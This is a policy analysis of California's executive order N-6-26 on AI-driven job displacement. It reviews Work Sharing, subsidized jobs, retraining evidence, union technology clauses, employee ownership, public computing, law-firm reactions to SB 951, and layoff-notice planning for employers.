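Work Sharing might still help where people leave at a steady rate. Suppose a company has 100 customer service workers, AI reduces the work by 20%, and 15% of the staff quit or retire each year. Instead of laying off 20 people, the company could put everyone on a four-day week and stop replacing those who leave. As the staff shrank, the remaining workers would get their hours back. The department would reach 80 people after about 16 months, so a single renewal of the Work Sharing plan would be enough. The 20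 jobs would still disappear, but nobody would be laid off. EDD would first have to accept that automation counts as a reduction in services, or the Legislature would have to say so.

Germany deals with permanent job loss separately. One version of *Kurzarbeit* supports people for up to a year after their employer eliminates their jobs, while they look for work through a temporary "transfer company". Since 2024, another benefit has replaced part of the wages of workers who retrain for a different job at the same company. These would be better models for AI-related layoffs than a larger Work Sharing program. The order's request for a comparison with other countries gave the Labor Agency a reason to study them. California would need a statute and a new source of money to copy either one.

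### Subsidized jobs

The agency also had to review "temporary subsidized employment programs like CalWORKs/JobsNOW". CalWORKs gives cash aid and job services to low-income families with children, and counties can use some of its money to pay part or all of a participant's wages for several months. JobsNOW, a San Francisco program that began in 2009 with federal stimulus money, reimburses employers who hire eligible residents. Subsidized jobs let employers try out workers at low cost while giving those workers a wage and a recent reference.

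Many workers displaced by AI wouldn't qualify for CalWORKs. A laid-off developer with no children can't get it, and one with children may have too much in savings or a spouse who earns too much. To cover displaced workers generally, the Legislature would have to widen eligibility or set up a separate program. The Department of Social Services and the counties run CalWORKs, so the Labor Agency could not redesign it alone.

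The evidence that subsidized jobs lead to lasting work is mixed. Cummings and Bloom (2020) reviewed 13 programs in *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* Most raised employment and earnings while the subsidized jobs lasted, but the gains usually shrank afterwards and persisted in only some programs. The participants included people leaving prison and parents who owed child support. A displaced bookkeeper with experience faces different problems, and may not need to prove to an employer that she can hold down a job.

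The type of employer seems to matter. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined the results of more than 200 studies of employment programs around the world and found that temporary public-sector jobs had little effect, and sometimes a negative one, on later employment. Subsidies for private employers did better, especially after a couple of years. One likely reason is that a private employer can keep a good worker when the subsidy ends, while a city parks department may have no permanent job to offer. The study also found larger benefits for the long-term unemployed, which supports reserving the money for people who have been out of work for months.

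Subsidized jobs are also expensive. Paying $20 an hour for 30 hours a week over six months costs $15,600 per person, or $15.6 million for 1,000 people, before administrative costs. If employers would have hired 300 of them anyway, each additional job costs about $22,300. Targeting people whose unemployment benefits have run out would lower that figure, because employers are less likely to hire them without a subsidy.

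### Paid service and volunteering

The California Service Corps is a group of state programs that pay people modest amounts for work such as tutoring, tree planting and running food banks. One of them, College Corps, has offered students $10,000 for 450 hours of service, or about $22 an hour. The order asked the agency to explore expanding the corps and a related program, Corps to Careers, so that people get experience relevant to their future work.

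Service could suit a graduate who can't find a first job. It would give her some income, a supervisor who can recommend her, and recent experience to list on applications. For a 45-year-old with a mortgage, the pay for 450 hours would cover only a few months of bills.

Unpaid volunteering is easier to expand. Spera, Ghertner and colleagues (2013) found in *Volunteering as a Pathway to Employment* that out-of-work Americans who volunteered had 27% higher odds of finding a job than those who didn't. But people who volunteer may be healthier, better connected or more motivated, so volunteering may explain only part of the difference. People collecting unemployment benefits must remain available for paid work, so a fixed full-time volunteer commitment could put their benefits at risk.

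The Labor Agency and the Governor's service office could advertise existing openings to unemployed people without new legislation. EDD could do it cheaply, since it already hears from claimants every two weeks when they confirm they are still out of work. But advertising can't help many people if the programs have few places, and adding paid places would require money from the state budget or AmeriCorps, the federal program that funds part of the corps.

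## Training, union contracts and sharing the gains from AI

N-6-26 also asked agencies to review job training, study how unions bargain over new technology, and look for ways to share AI's profits more widely. Most of this work was due on 15 October 2026 or had no deadline. The main public results so far are an AI literacy course with 500 initial participants and a guide for local workforce boards, which will probably not be finished until mid-2027. Research suggests that retraining can help displaced workers, but short, general courses have worked less well than long or technical ones. Some unions have won real protection from new technology, but only about 6% of private-sector workers nationwide belong to a union. Giving people a share of AI's profits could reach far more workers, but it would cost a great deal.

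### The review of training programs

The Labor Agency had to check that the state's training programs are "fit for purpose" and aimed at growing industries. The training system includes 45 local workforce boards and 116 community colleges and spends nearly $1 billion a year, according to the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *California's AI Workforce Advantage*.

In the order's recitals, Newsom credited his administration with supporting more than 674,000 places in programs that combine work and training. He also credited the Jobs First program with helping to train more than 142,000 workers in 2025. Neither figure measures how many people earned more as a result. A useful review would compare each program's trainees with similar people who didn't enroll, and name programs to shrink as well as expand.

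The Silicon Valley Leadership Group wants the state to plan training around tasks and skills instead of the number of jobs in each occupation, because AI often changes part of a job without eliminating it. That makes sense for a bookkeeper who keeps her job but needs to learn new software. The state would still have to count jobs, though, because workers who have lost theirs need to know which occupations are hiring.

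### Does retraining work?

The largest American experiment on federally funded training found little benefit. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Fortson, Rotz and colleagues randomly divided job seekers in 28 areas into three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get one-on-one career counseling, and the third could get all of this plus money for training. Access to a counselor raised earnings over the next 30 months by roughly 7% to 20%, depending on the data source. Adding access to training money produced no measurable further gain. But many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, and 30 months may be too short for any benefits to show, since people earn less while they study.

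Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) followed workers for longer and found more encouraging results. It examined Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offered training and extended unemployment benefits to workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Whether a group of workers qualified depended partly on which official happened to review its case, because some were more lenient than others. Hyman used this variation to estimate that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

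The earnings gains from training also depend on what people study. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) used earnings records and college transcripts from Washington State. A year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. For technical, math and science courses, the gains were 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses added little or nothing. People chose their own courses, so these estimates are less certain than results from an experiment.

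Suppose a bookkeeper earning $50,000 loses her job, and her earnings then settle 25% lower, at $37,500. Displaced workers in Pennsylvania had similar losses. A year of average courses would raise her earnings to about $42,400, and a year of technical courses would raise them to about $48,400. Even after the technical courses, she would earn slightly less than before, and she would also lose income while studying.

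Some of the best experimental results come from programs that train people for a particular industry and work closely with its employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of these programs and found earnings gains of about 12% to 34%. The programs screened applicants carefully and mostly served low-wage workers, so a large state program for displaced office workers might produce smaller gains.

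All these studies predate today's AI. Retraining helps workers only if the new occupation lasts, and a course that prepares bookkeepers for junior programming jobs could leave them exposed to AI again. The Labor Agency can reduce that risk by paying for courses only where employers have vacancies and by funding more career counselors. The experimental evidence is stronger for career counselors than for training grants.

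### The playbook for local workforce boards

The order asked the Employment Development Department (EDD) for an AI playbook. The closest thing to it is the California AI Workforce Blueprint, which the California Workforce Association is writing with a grant of nearly $750,000 that EDD awarded it in June. The US Department of Labor funded the entire grant, according to EDD's *California Invests in the Future by Preparing Workers and Employers*. The association's *Blueprint Design Team · Charter* describes the project as "anchored in" N-6-26, so it is fairly likely that the blueprint is meant to serve as the playbook, although the association doesn't call it that.

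Three local boards are helping to design the blueprint. Each receives $50,000, holds two meetings with local workers and employers, and takes part for about 12 months, according to the California Workforce Association's *California AI Workforce Blueprint*. The association scheduled the design team's first meeting for 12 August and the first local meetings for the week of 31 August. If the work takes a full year, the boards will finish around August 2027, ten months after the 15 October 2026 deadline, though that deadline may not apply to the playbook.

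Testing the finished blueprint on a real layoff would be a good way to judge it. When a local board receives notice that a company is cutting 60 customer service agents, its staff need to know which nearby employers are hiring people with similar skills, what those jobs pay, which courses would help, and which federal funds can cover the cost. This information would be much more useful than general advice about learning to use AI.

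The California Workforce Association's *Beyond the WARN Notice*, a guide to preventing layoffs, reports that the boards left $4.8 million unspent in the 2024–25 program year, or 24% of their money for preventing and responding to layoffs. The association blames a lack of awareness of what the rules allow. For example, boards can spend up to 20% of their federal funds for adults and dislocated workers on training people who still have jobs. The state awarded the association another $250,000 for technical help to improve how boards handle layoffs, according to the Employment Development Department's *California Awards $250,000 to Support Workers and Businesses to Stay Competitive*.

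Ventura County offers a possible model for early help. Its board used financial stress scores to find struggling companies, served 85 of them, and reported saving 201 jobs, though nobody knows how many of those jobs would have survived anyway. More importantly, this approach could miss layoffs caused by AI, because a profitable company that replaces its support staff with a chatbot wouldn't show up as financially stressed. Boards would have to ask healthy companies about their automation plans as well.

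### AI-Ready California

The state's most visible new training program is AI-Ready California, an online course in AI literacy that began in July with 500 people in the San Diego area. They are community college students and unemployment claimants in a federal reemployment program. One part of the course covers privacy and responsible use, and the other covers using AI at work and in a job search. People who finish get a micro-credential meant to show employers that they understand AI, according to the California Labor & Workforce Development Agency's *California launches first-in-nation AI literacy micro-credential program* (2026). Amazon Web Services and the education software company Instructure helped develop the program.

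AI-Ready California needs to offer more than the basics, which participants could already learn elsewhere for free. In April, the Employment Development Department's *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026) advertised a federal course that teaches AI by text message for about ten minutes a day over seven days. A credential could help if employers recognize it, but it won't help anyone stand out if nearly every applicant has one.

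The pilot is too small to show whether the course helps people find work. Suppose the state had offered it to half of 500 claimants by lottery, and 50% of the others found jobs within six months. Researchers could reliably detect a benefit only if at least about 62% of those offered the course found jobs, which would be a large gain for a short online course. The pilot can still show whether people finish the course and what they learn. Before expanding it statewide, the Labor Agency could run a lottery among several thousand claimants and use EDD's existing records to compare the wages of those who were offered the course with the wages of those who weren't.

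### Workforce Pell and other links to training

The proposals due on 17 November included recommendations for connecting unemployed workers to training. The order mentions one possible source of money, Workforce Pell Grants, which Congress created in 2025 and which became available in July 2026. Ordinary Pell Grants help low-income students pay for college but generally exclude courses shorter than 15 weeks. Workforce Pell covers courses of 8 to 14 weeks with 150 to 599 hours of teaching. The state's governor must approve each course as preparation for jobs in demand. At least 70% of students must finish the course, and at least 70% of graduates must find work.

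The grants are modest because they depend on the length of the course. A 10-week, 300-hour course is a third of a 900-hour academic year, so a student could get at most $2,465, a third of the $7,395 annual maximum. Many displaced workers could also appear to earn too much to qualify, because colleges normally assess income from two years earlier, when a laid-off software developer might have earned $104,000. A college's financial aid office can use the developer's current income instead, but the developer has to know to ask for this.

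The Labor Agency could make this easier by telling claimants about the option and giving colleges a standard form that confirms a layoff. EDD could also approve every Workforce Pell course in advance for California Training Benefits, which lets people collect unemployment insurance while they study instead of looking for work. Otherwise a claimant might turn down a free course for fear of losing $450 a week.

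Easier access wouldn't guarantee better jobs. The US Department of Education tested similar grants by lottery and reported the results in *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs* (2020). Offering a grant for a short course raised enrollment by about 15 percentage points and completion by about 9, but a later follow-up found no clear gain in employment or earnings. The new completion and job-placement rules may screen out some weak courses. California could also publish what graduates of each course earn compared with similar people who didn't take it.

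The order also asked, but couldn't require, colleges and universities to expand on-the-job training and preparation for AI. The Legislature has since made part of this compulsory. In September Newsom signed a bill requiring public colleges to train students, faculty and staff on AI, as Newsroom America reported in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Paid work experience for students is harder to provide because colleges need employers to offer places.

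### What unions have won

The Labor Agency also had to review how union contracts deal with new technology, and "what can be learned from unionized workplaces". It could start with the UC Berkeley Labor Center's searchable collection of contract clauses on technology. Finding out what happened after unions and employers agreed to those clauses would be harder than reviewing the clauses, and more valuable.

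Hollywood writers won some of the best-known AI clauses in 2023, after a 148-day strike. A studio can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if material it gives them was generated by AI. It can't count AI output as a writer's work, so it can't use an AI-written draft to cut someone's credit or pay.

Those rules protect employed writers but do not preserve the number of jobs. The Writers Guild of America West reported 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. Studios were ordering fewer shows, and AI was probably not the main reason. The contract also did not settle whether anyone could train AI on writers' past scripts. In December 2024 the guild was still urging studios to sue technology companies for doing so.

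California's dockworkers have bargained over automation for much longer. In 1960 their union let West Coast employers bring in new machinery and drop rules that required unnecessary labor. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and a wage guarantee, and promised not to lay off fully registered workers. As Marc Levinson recounts in *The Box* (2006), cargo grew so much that the guarantee was hardly needed. The deal did less for casual workers, who lacked full registration.

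In 2008 the dockworkers' union accepted robotic equipment in exchange for the work of maintaining it. Researchers disagree about how automation affected work at the two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach that adopted it. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a study for the employers' association, found that paid hours there rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at other terminals. The Economic Roundtable (2022), in a union-supported study, estimated that automation eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the two terminals in 2020 and 2021. Both could be right if the automated terminals handled so much extra cargo that total hours rose even though each container needed less labor.

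The Culinary Union's contracts with large Las Vegas casino companies deal more directly with notice and retraining. Since 2018, they have required up to 180 days' warning of new technology and free training to use it. That is up to three times the notice Cal-WARN requires, and it comes before the company installs the technology, while Cal-WARN notice comes before layoffs. Outsiders have little evidence of how well these terms work because employers and unions usually settle disputes about them privately, but the Labor Agency could have asked both sides.

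The best argument for bargaining is that workers and managers know their own workplace. They can agree to automate dull tasks, retrain the people affected, and share some of the savings, without a state agency having to write one rule for ports, casinos and film studios. Dockworkers and screenwriters could win these terms because a strike would shut down their industries, but call-center workers have much less power, especially if their employer can move the work abroad or replace them with software during a strike.

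### Extending the lessons to workers without a union

Reed Smith, a law firm that advises employers, expects that the state could use the review to extend union protections to other workplaces by law. Under federal labor law, states generally can't force a private employer without a union to bargain with its staff, or dictate what a union contract must contain. But they can set minimum standards for everyone, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Massachusetts* (1985).

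California could require larger employers to warn staff 90 days before using AI to replace a significant part of their work, and to offer them training for other openings. It probably couldn't require employers to get workers' consent through bargaining. A notice and training requirement would cover many more people than union contracts do, but it would lack much of the flexibility that makes bargaining attractive. For example, a clinic adopting an AI note-taker might have to follow the same procedure as a bank automating its loan department.

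A middle option is a council that sets standards for one industry. California already has one for fast food, with members representing workers, restaurant owners and the public. A similar council for call centers could negotiate rules on AI for workers without a union. Employers would probably object that it could raise costs even for companies that treat their staff well. The Labor Agency's review would be most useful if the agency identified which contract clauses would work as general law and which need a union to enforce them.

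### Employee ownership

GO-Biz had to look for ways to support employee-owned companies, including by studying regulatory barriers and what other states do. The usual forms are the employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) and the worker cooperative. In an ESOP, a trust buys shares for the staff, often with a loan that the company repays from its profits, and workers cash in their shares when they leave or retire. In a cooperative, workers usually buy a small stake and each get one vote. California had more than 100 cooperatives and almost 800 companies with ESOPs in 2022, according to *Governor Newsom Signs Ground-Breaking Law Giving Workers a Chance to Become Owners*, an article by Project Equity, a group that promotes employee ownership.

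Employee ownership is appealing because automation tends to benefit a company's owners. Suppose an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) owns 30% of a company with 100 workers, and AI raises the company's annual profit by $2 million. The workers' share of the increase would be $600,000, or $6,000 each if they hold equal stakes. That share could matter a lot to workers if their wages stagnate while profits grow.

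The example looks worse if the profit comes from cutting 20 of the 100 jobs. The remaining 80 workers could eventually own the whole 30% and gain $7,500 each, which would give them a financial reason to support the layoffs. The 20 who left would get only the value of the shares they had already earned. Workers also take a risk when both their wages and their savings depend on one company. Employee-owned companies do seem less likely to cut staff in recessions, as Kurtulus and Kruse found in *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* (2017), but companies that choose this model may already have been more loyal to their workers.

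The barriers to employee ownership are mostly practical. Many retiring owners have never heard of it, and setting up an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) requires expensive lawyers and valuations. Banks may hesitate to lend to workers who have little collateral. State law also restricts ownership of some professional businesses, such as law and medical practices, to people with a license. GO-Biz could propose a tax credit for conversion costs, like Colorado's, or state loan guarantees.

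Much of this assignment repeats an existing law. The California Legislature's *California Employee Ownership Act* (2022), which Newsom signed, created an Employee Ownership Hub inside GO-Biz to reduce the same kinds of barriers, but only if legislators funded it. The California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* lists GO-Biz's significant funding changes for 2026–27, which include $10 million for local journalism and $400,000 for work with emerging industries such as AI, but nothing for employee ownership. GO-Biz could still be paying for the hub from its existing budget. The simplest way to judge its work is to count how many companies convert to employee ownership each year and how many GO-Biz helped.

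### A stake for every resident

Universal basic capital would share profits with everyone, including people who don't work for a company that uses AI. Newsom's office promoted the idea, but the order left it out, and no agency had to report on it.

The strongest argument for a public fund that owns shares in companies is that residents would not have to prove that AI took their job to receive money from it. If AI made those companies much more profitable while reducing the need for workers, the fund would grow and residents would receive part of the gains. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the payments did not reduce overall employment there, although more people worked part-time.

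The main difficulty is how large the fund would have to be. California has about 39.5 million residents, so paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost $39.5 billion. If the fund could safely pay out 4% a year, it would need to hold almost $1 trillion. That is about four times the state's annual General Fund spending, which the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* reports as $251 billion. A $100 billion fund would still be very large by state standards but would pay each resident only about $100 a year.

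California could start smaller, with its CalKIDS savings accounts, which already provide up to $1,500 per child. Even if the state invested the full amount at birth and earned 5% a year above inflation, the account would be worth only about $3,600 when the child turned 18. That might pay for some books or a short course, but it wouldn't replace a salary. A large fund would take decades to build, and people who lose their jobs in 2027 would need other help.

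### AI companies' revenue

One option for the Government Operations Agency was a voluntary or mandatory program to direct part of AI companies' revenue to projects that serve the public. The order mentions AI for clean water, food security and health, among other uses. Reed Smith warned its clients that a mandatory program could mean a state levy on AI companies.

A levy of this kind could resemble the charge that customers of California's large electric utilities already pay to fund energy research. If AI companies sold $20 billion of services a year in California, a 1% levy would raise $200 million a year. The state could spend the money on tools that few customers would buy, such as software that helps small water districts find contamination. The levy would also provide steadier funding than a voluntary program, which might end when a company's profits fell.

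Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, including small businesses and schools. They might also challenge the levy in court, since federal law bars states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. People would also disagree about which projects serve the public good, and companies might lobby for grants to build products they had already planned.

California could also fund these projects without a new levy, because the AI boom already brings in a lot of tax revenue. The California Senate Republican Caucus says AI helped support a budget that projects $18 billion more in tax revenue over three years than Newsom expected in January. The caucus doesn't estimate how much of the increase comes from AI, and it warns that spending has become unsustainable. From January 2027, the state will also extend its sales tax to downloaded software, which the California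 State Budget projects will raise $900 million a year for the General Fund. Legislators could spend some of this money on public-interest AI, but it would have to compete with schools, health care and other state programs. The main attraction of a dedicated levy is that it would avoid this competition, but that also gives legislators a reason to be wary of it.

### Computing power for public purposes

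The agency could also recommend giving researchers access to public computing power. University scientists often can't afford enough specialized chips to train or test large AI systems, which leaves much of that research to the companies that sell these systems. Public access would let outsiders check companies' safety claims and work on problems with little commercial value.

The Government Operations Agency must send legislators a CalCompute report by 1 January that sets out a plan for such a facility. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a 14-member group of academics, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technology experts must estimate the cost, suggest funding sources, and explain how the state would choose users. The statute takes effect only if legislators fund it, so the facility could still be a long way off even after the plan is finished.

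Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that several colleges are already building data centers and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, while the University of California and the community colleges discuss expanding the idea. This shows demand for computing power that commercial AI companies don't control. It also raises the risk that the state will pay for a central facility while campuses separately buy similar equipment.

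Cost is again the main objection. New York launched Empire AI, a computing center its universities share, and planned to spend more than $400 million in public and private money on it. A state center in California would need skilled staff, and it would need new equipment every few years because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Renting computing power from cloud companies would be cheaper to start and easier to stop, but the state would depend on some of the companies it wanted researchers to examine. CalCompute's statute calls for a platform that the state or university fully owns, so the Government Operations Agency would need to explain why ownership is worth the extra cost.

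## How employers and their lawyers responded

Law firms agreed that N-6-26 put no immediate duty on private employers, but they disagreed about how soon new duties would follow and how much employers should prepare. Fisher Phillips saw the 180-day review as an argument for delaying SB 951. Legislators passed the bill anyway, and its AI disclosures are the main new requirement for a company planning layoffs in early 2027. Most of the other preparation lawyers recommended is optional. No law-firm alert about the Labor Agency's November recommendations had turned up by 6 December 2026, which is unsurprising because the text was not public.

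### How urgent the advice was

Labor attorneys saw few immediate implications for employers, according to the Daily Journal's *Newsom AI order puts employers on notice*. Some firms mostly told clients to monitor developments. Fisher Phillips suggested that employers follow the Cal-WARN review, SB 951 and any severance proposals, and keep records of how they adopt AI. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) recommended no particular changes and pointed out that the order lacks the force of law. It also noted that the White House had told the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state AI laws, though the department had challenged only one by June.

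Other firms wanted employers to act sooner. In the spring, before Newsom signed the order, Ogletree Deakins suggested that companies list the AI tools they were using, and any they were considering for work that employees do now. Duane Morris' *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026) advised employers to write down their reasons for AI-related decisions, check whether layoffs fall more heavily on particular groups, and audit their AI tools and vendors. K&L Gates' *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026) warned that "the window to get ahead of new obligations is narrowing", but said little about what to do in the meantime.

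Dechert's *Governor Newsom's AI Executive Order* (2026) gave the most urgent advice, telling employers to expect a "quick impact". It advised them to plan layoffs around the notice and severance rules it expected, test their AI tools for bias, and treat EDD's dashboard as potential evidence in lawsuits. It also predicted that more white-collar workers would try to unionize, and that the order's references to worker ownership would encourage employees to ask for a share of profits.

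Dechert's urgency came partly from misreading the order. The firm dated the Cal-WARN review to 15 October instead of 17 November and treated severance as part of it. It also expected the state to publish the August research review, which it thought would give workers "a ready-made evidentiary foundation" for discrimination claims. The order didn't require publication, and a survey of academic research would reveal little about any one employer. The dashboard is also weak evidence for such claims, because it doesn't identify employers and can't show that AI caused a job loss.

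Planning a layoff in early 2027 around a future severance law also seems premature, because a law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. Law firms use these alerts to attract clients, so they have some reason to stress urgency.

Newsom signed SB 951 four months after the order, so the firms that expected quick action were partly right. But the bill didn't result from the order, since Senator Reyes had introduced it in February. Reed Smith came closest to predicting this outcome when it wrote that SB 951 "could overtake" the Cal-WARN review.

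### Employers don't have to report to EDD

Several alerts gave the impression that the order requires businesses to report on their use of AI. Reed Smith listed "biannual employer reporting" among the order's four main directives. CDF Labor Law wrote in *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order To Confront Economic Impacts of AI* (2026) that the order mandates reports from state agencies and "industry partners".

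The order actually requires EDD to publish "a summary of feedback from businesses" twice a year through 2027, but it doesn't require any business to provide that feedback. Reed Smith quoted the correct wording further down in its alert, and Akin Gump described the task accurately.

Reed Smith's broader worry was that the summaries could lead to stricter rules. It cited a 2020 law, SB 973, which required employers with at least 100 employees to send the state data on pay and demographics. Two years later, SB 1162 expanded that reporting and required employers to include pay ranges in job advertisements. The warning is reasonable, but the 2020 reports were mandatory from the start, so the example shows legislators expanding an existing duty rather than making voluntary feedback mandatory.

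### The argument for delaying SB 951

Fisher Phillips argued that Newsom had chosen to study the problem first and legislate later. The Labor Agency's recommendations were due in mid-November, after the election, so the firm said passing SB 951 in August would "undercut the very process the Governor just set in motion". It thought employers could use this argument to persuade legislators to wait, and the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition later made much the same case.

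A good counterargument is that the study needed information only employers had. In July, staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee wrote that policymakers lacked reliable data on when, where and how AI was contributing to layoffs. The Labor Agency could review Cal-WARN without that data, but it couldn't get the data from legal analysis. Requiring employers to disclose AI's role would provide at least some of it.

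The Assembly passed SB 951 on 31 August in a party-line vote of 56 to 15, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026). But legislators had narrowed the bill so much that employers avoided most of what they had objected to.

On hiring, the Legislature did choose to study the issue first, asking EDD for a report instead of requiring notices from employers. The order may have helped employers win that change, but legislators had other reasons to narrow the bill, including its cost and its overlap with Cal-WARN.

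### What employers said for themselves

Law-firm alerts show what lawyers think their clients should worry about, which may differ from what the clients think. News coverage can make the two hard to tell apart. For example, CFO Dive, a publication for finance executives, quoted the law firm Fisher Phillips, not a company, to explain the order's likely effect on business.

Business associations speak for employers more directly, but their best-documented positions are on bills, not the order. The Chamber opposed both SB 951 and SB 947, which restricts automated firing decisions, because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau opposed both bills as burdens on employers and described SB 951 as imposing requirements similar to plant-closing notices on job cuts "allegedly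 related" to technology. That would have been fair for the early drafts, but the version that passed only added information to notices that employers already had to send.

The Chamber's coalition praised the order's review of Cal-WARN while asking legislators to postpone SB 951. That praise doesn't show whether its members would support the Labor Agency's recommendations, especially if the agency proposed longer notice or mandatory severance. Cities and counties had also objected to SB 951 as employers, but they were responding to the bill rather than the order.

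Michael Goldfarb, the employment attorney who runs Guardian HR, told Giella in December that he would like more specific rules and a national standard, while some other employer advisers wanted less regulation. He wants a human to make the final decision on any firing and record the reason, and he wants workers to get a plain-English notice when AI played a role. In return, he thinks employers should get credit for commissioning independent bias audits and fixing any problems the audits find.

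### Planning AI-related layoffs in early 2027

The company in the earlier example has 120 employees and plans to lay off 60 on 5 April 2027. It is replacing 35 customer service agents with a chatbot and cutting 25 sales jobs because it lost a large contract. The steps below combine what the law requires with the more useful parts of the lawyers' advice. Shorter hours and union bargaining come before the legal thresholds because they could change how many people the company lays off.

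1. **Record the reasons (optional, but some records are mandatory).** The company should write down when it tested the chatbot, how many calls the chatbot could handle, and when the sales contract ended. SB 951 doesn't require this record, but the company will need the facts for its notice. A common mistake is to write the explanation after someone challenges the layoffs, when it will look like an excuse.

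The company should also compare the people it is laying off with those it is keeping. Duane Morris recommends this even when AI played no part. If the company lays off 30 of its 40 workers aged 40 or over and 30 of its 80 younger workers, the older group's layoff rate is 75%, twice the younger group's 37.5%. That difference doesn't prove discrimination, but the company should be able to explain it.

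Using AI to choose which workers to lay off raises different issues from using it to do their work. K&L Gates notes that state civil rights rules have covered the use of AI in employment decisions, including how employers keep records, since October 2025. SB 947's requirement for human review will not apply until July 2027.

2. **Consider shorter hours (optional).** Work Sharing could suit the sales team, whose work has fallen, better than the agents, whose jobs the company is eliminating permanently. If shorter hours saved all 25 sales jobs, the company would lay off only 35 people, too few to require a Cal-WARN notice or an AI disclosure. Employers often make the mistake of considering this only after they have announced layoffs.

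Work Sharing allows employers to cut hours by up to 60%, but the federal WARN Act counts a cut of more than half as a job loss if it lasts six months. Cutting the 25 sales workers' hours by 60% for that long could bring the federal total back to 60. The company could also retrain some of the agents for other openings, as Rosenquist, MacDonald and colleagues suggest in *California Executive Order Focuses on Worker Protections for Disruption Caused by AI*.

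3. **Check union duties (required if the workers have a union).** Federal law requires private employers to bargain with a union over how automation affects its members, including job losses, retraining and pay, as Rosenquist and colleagues explain. N-6-26 didn't change this or give workers without a union a right to bargain. Sending a layoff notice doesn't satisfy the duty to bargain, and an employer that treats the two as the same could face a separate complaint.

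The union contract may also require earlier warning. If it required 180 days' notice of new technology, as some Las Vegas casino workers' contracts do, and the chatbot were due to go into use on 5 April, the company would have had to tell the union by 7 October 2026.

4. **Check the notice thresholds (required).** The company must count all 60 layoffs, whatever their cause. It would be a mistake to count only the 35 jobs that the chatbot is replacing and conclude that it falls below Cal-WARN's threshold of 50. It should also check the federal law, which can combine rounds of layoffs over 90 days.

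Legal alerts written before SB 951 was signed can be misleading. In May, Duane Morris accurately described a version of the bill that covered layoffs of 25 people, but that threshold was dropped before the bill became law. Littler's October alert on the signed law is a safer guide.

5. **Decide whether AI is a substantial cause (required if the company owes a notice).** The company has to make this judgment twice. It must first decide whether automation was a substantial cause of the mass layoff as a whole, then identify the individual layoffs that were substantially due to it. With 35 of the 60 jobs going to a chatbot, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. If the chatbot were replacing only five people, the company could argue that no AI disclosure was necessary.

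Rosenquist and colleagues distinguish four reasons for layoffs: replacing workers with automation, responding to poor productivity, moving money into AI, and cutting costs generally. Only the first clearly falls under SB 951. Giving one explanation for an entire layoff is risky because different jobs may be cut for different reasons.

6. **Draft and send the notice (required).** The notice is due by 4 February and must include SB 951's disclosures about the 35 agents. Reusing an old template is an easy mistake. One from 2025 would lack both the AI disclosure and the information about job services and food assistance that EDD has required since January 2026.

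The company shouldn't wait for EDD to provide a new form, because the signed law doesn't excuse employers if EDD is late. In May, EDD warned that changes to its computer systems might make a January 2027 start unworkable, according to the California Legislature's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). That warning concerned a broader version of the bill.

7. **Keep public statements consistent with the notice (advisable).** SB 951 doesn't regulate press releases, although securities law prohibits publicly traded companies from misleading investors. Problems can arise when different departments write the notice and the announcement. If the chief executive tells investors that AI made all 60 jobs unnecessary, while the notice attributes only 35 to the chatbot, the Labor Commissioner may reasonably ask which is true.

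Rosenquist and colleagues advise employers to word such statements carefully because the explanation could affect which legal duties apply. This is good advice if it means being accurate, but calling the 35 chatbot replacements a "restructuring" wouldn't remove the duty to disclose them. The safest approach is to base both the notice and the announcement on the record the company made in the first step.

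## How legislators and unions responded, and how a proposal could become law

Union leaders welcomed N-6-26 in May but complained that Newsom was studying job losses instead of acting to prevent them. Without waiting for the agencies' advice, the Legislature had passed SB 951 and limits on automated firing and workplace surveillance by 31 August, and Newsom signed them all on 30 September. The next steps depend on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra and a new Legislature, which convenes on 7 December 2026. Becerra has promised to track AI's effect on jobs and support displaced workers, but his AI platform doesn't mention severance or layoff notice. An ordinary bill on either subject would probably not take effect before January 2028.

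### Study or action

On the day Newsom signed the order, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed it but said "we have to take action now", according to CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways to ease* (2026). Her federation had already announced in February that it would sponsor or support two dozen bills on AI and work, as Piedmont Exedra's *‘Be on the right side of history’* (2026) reported.

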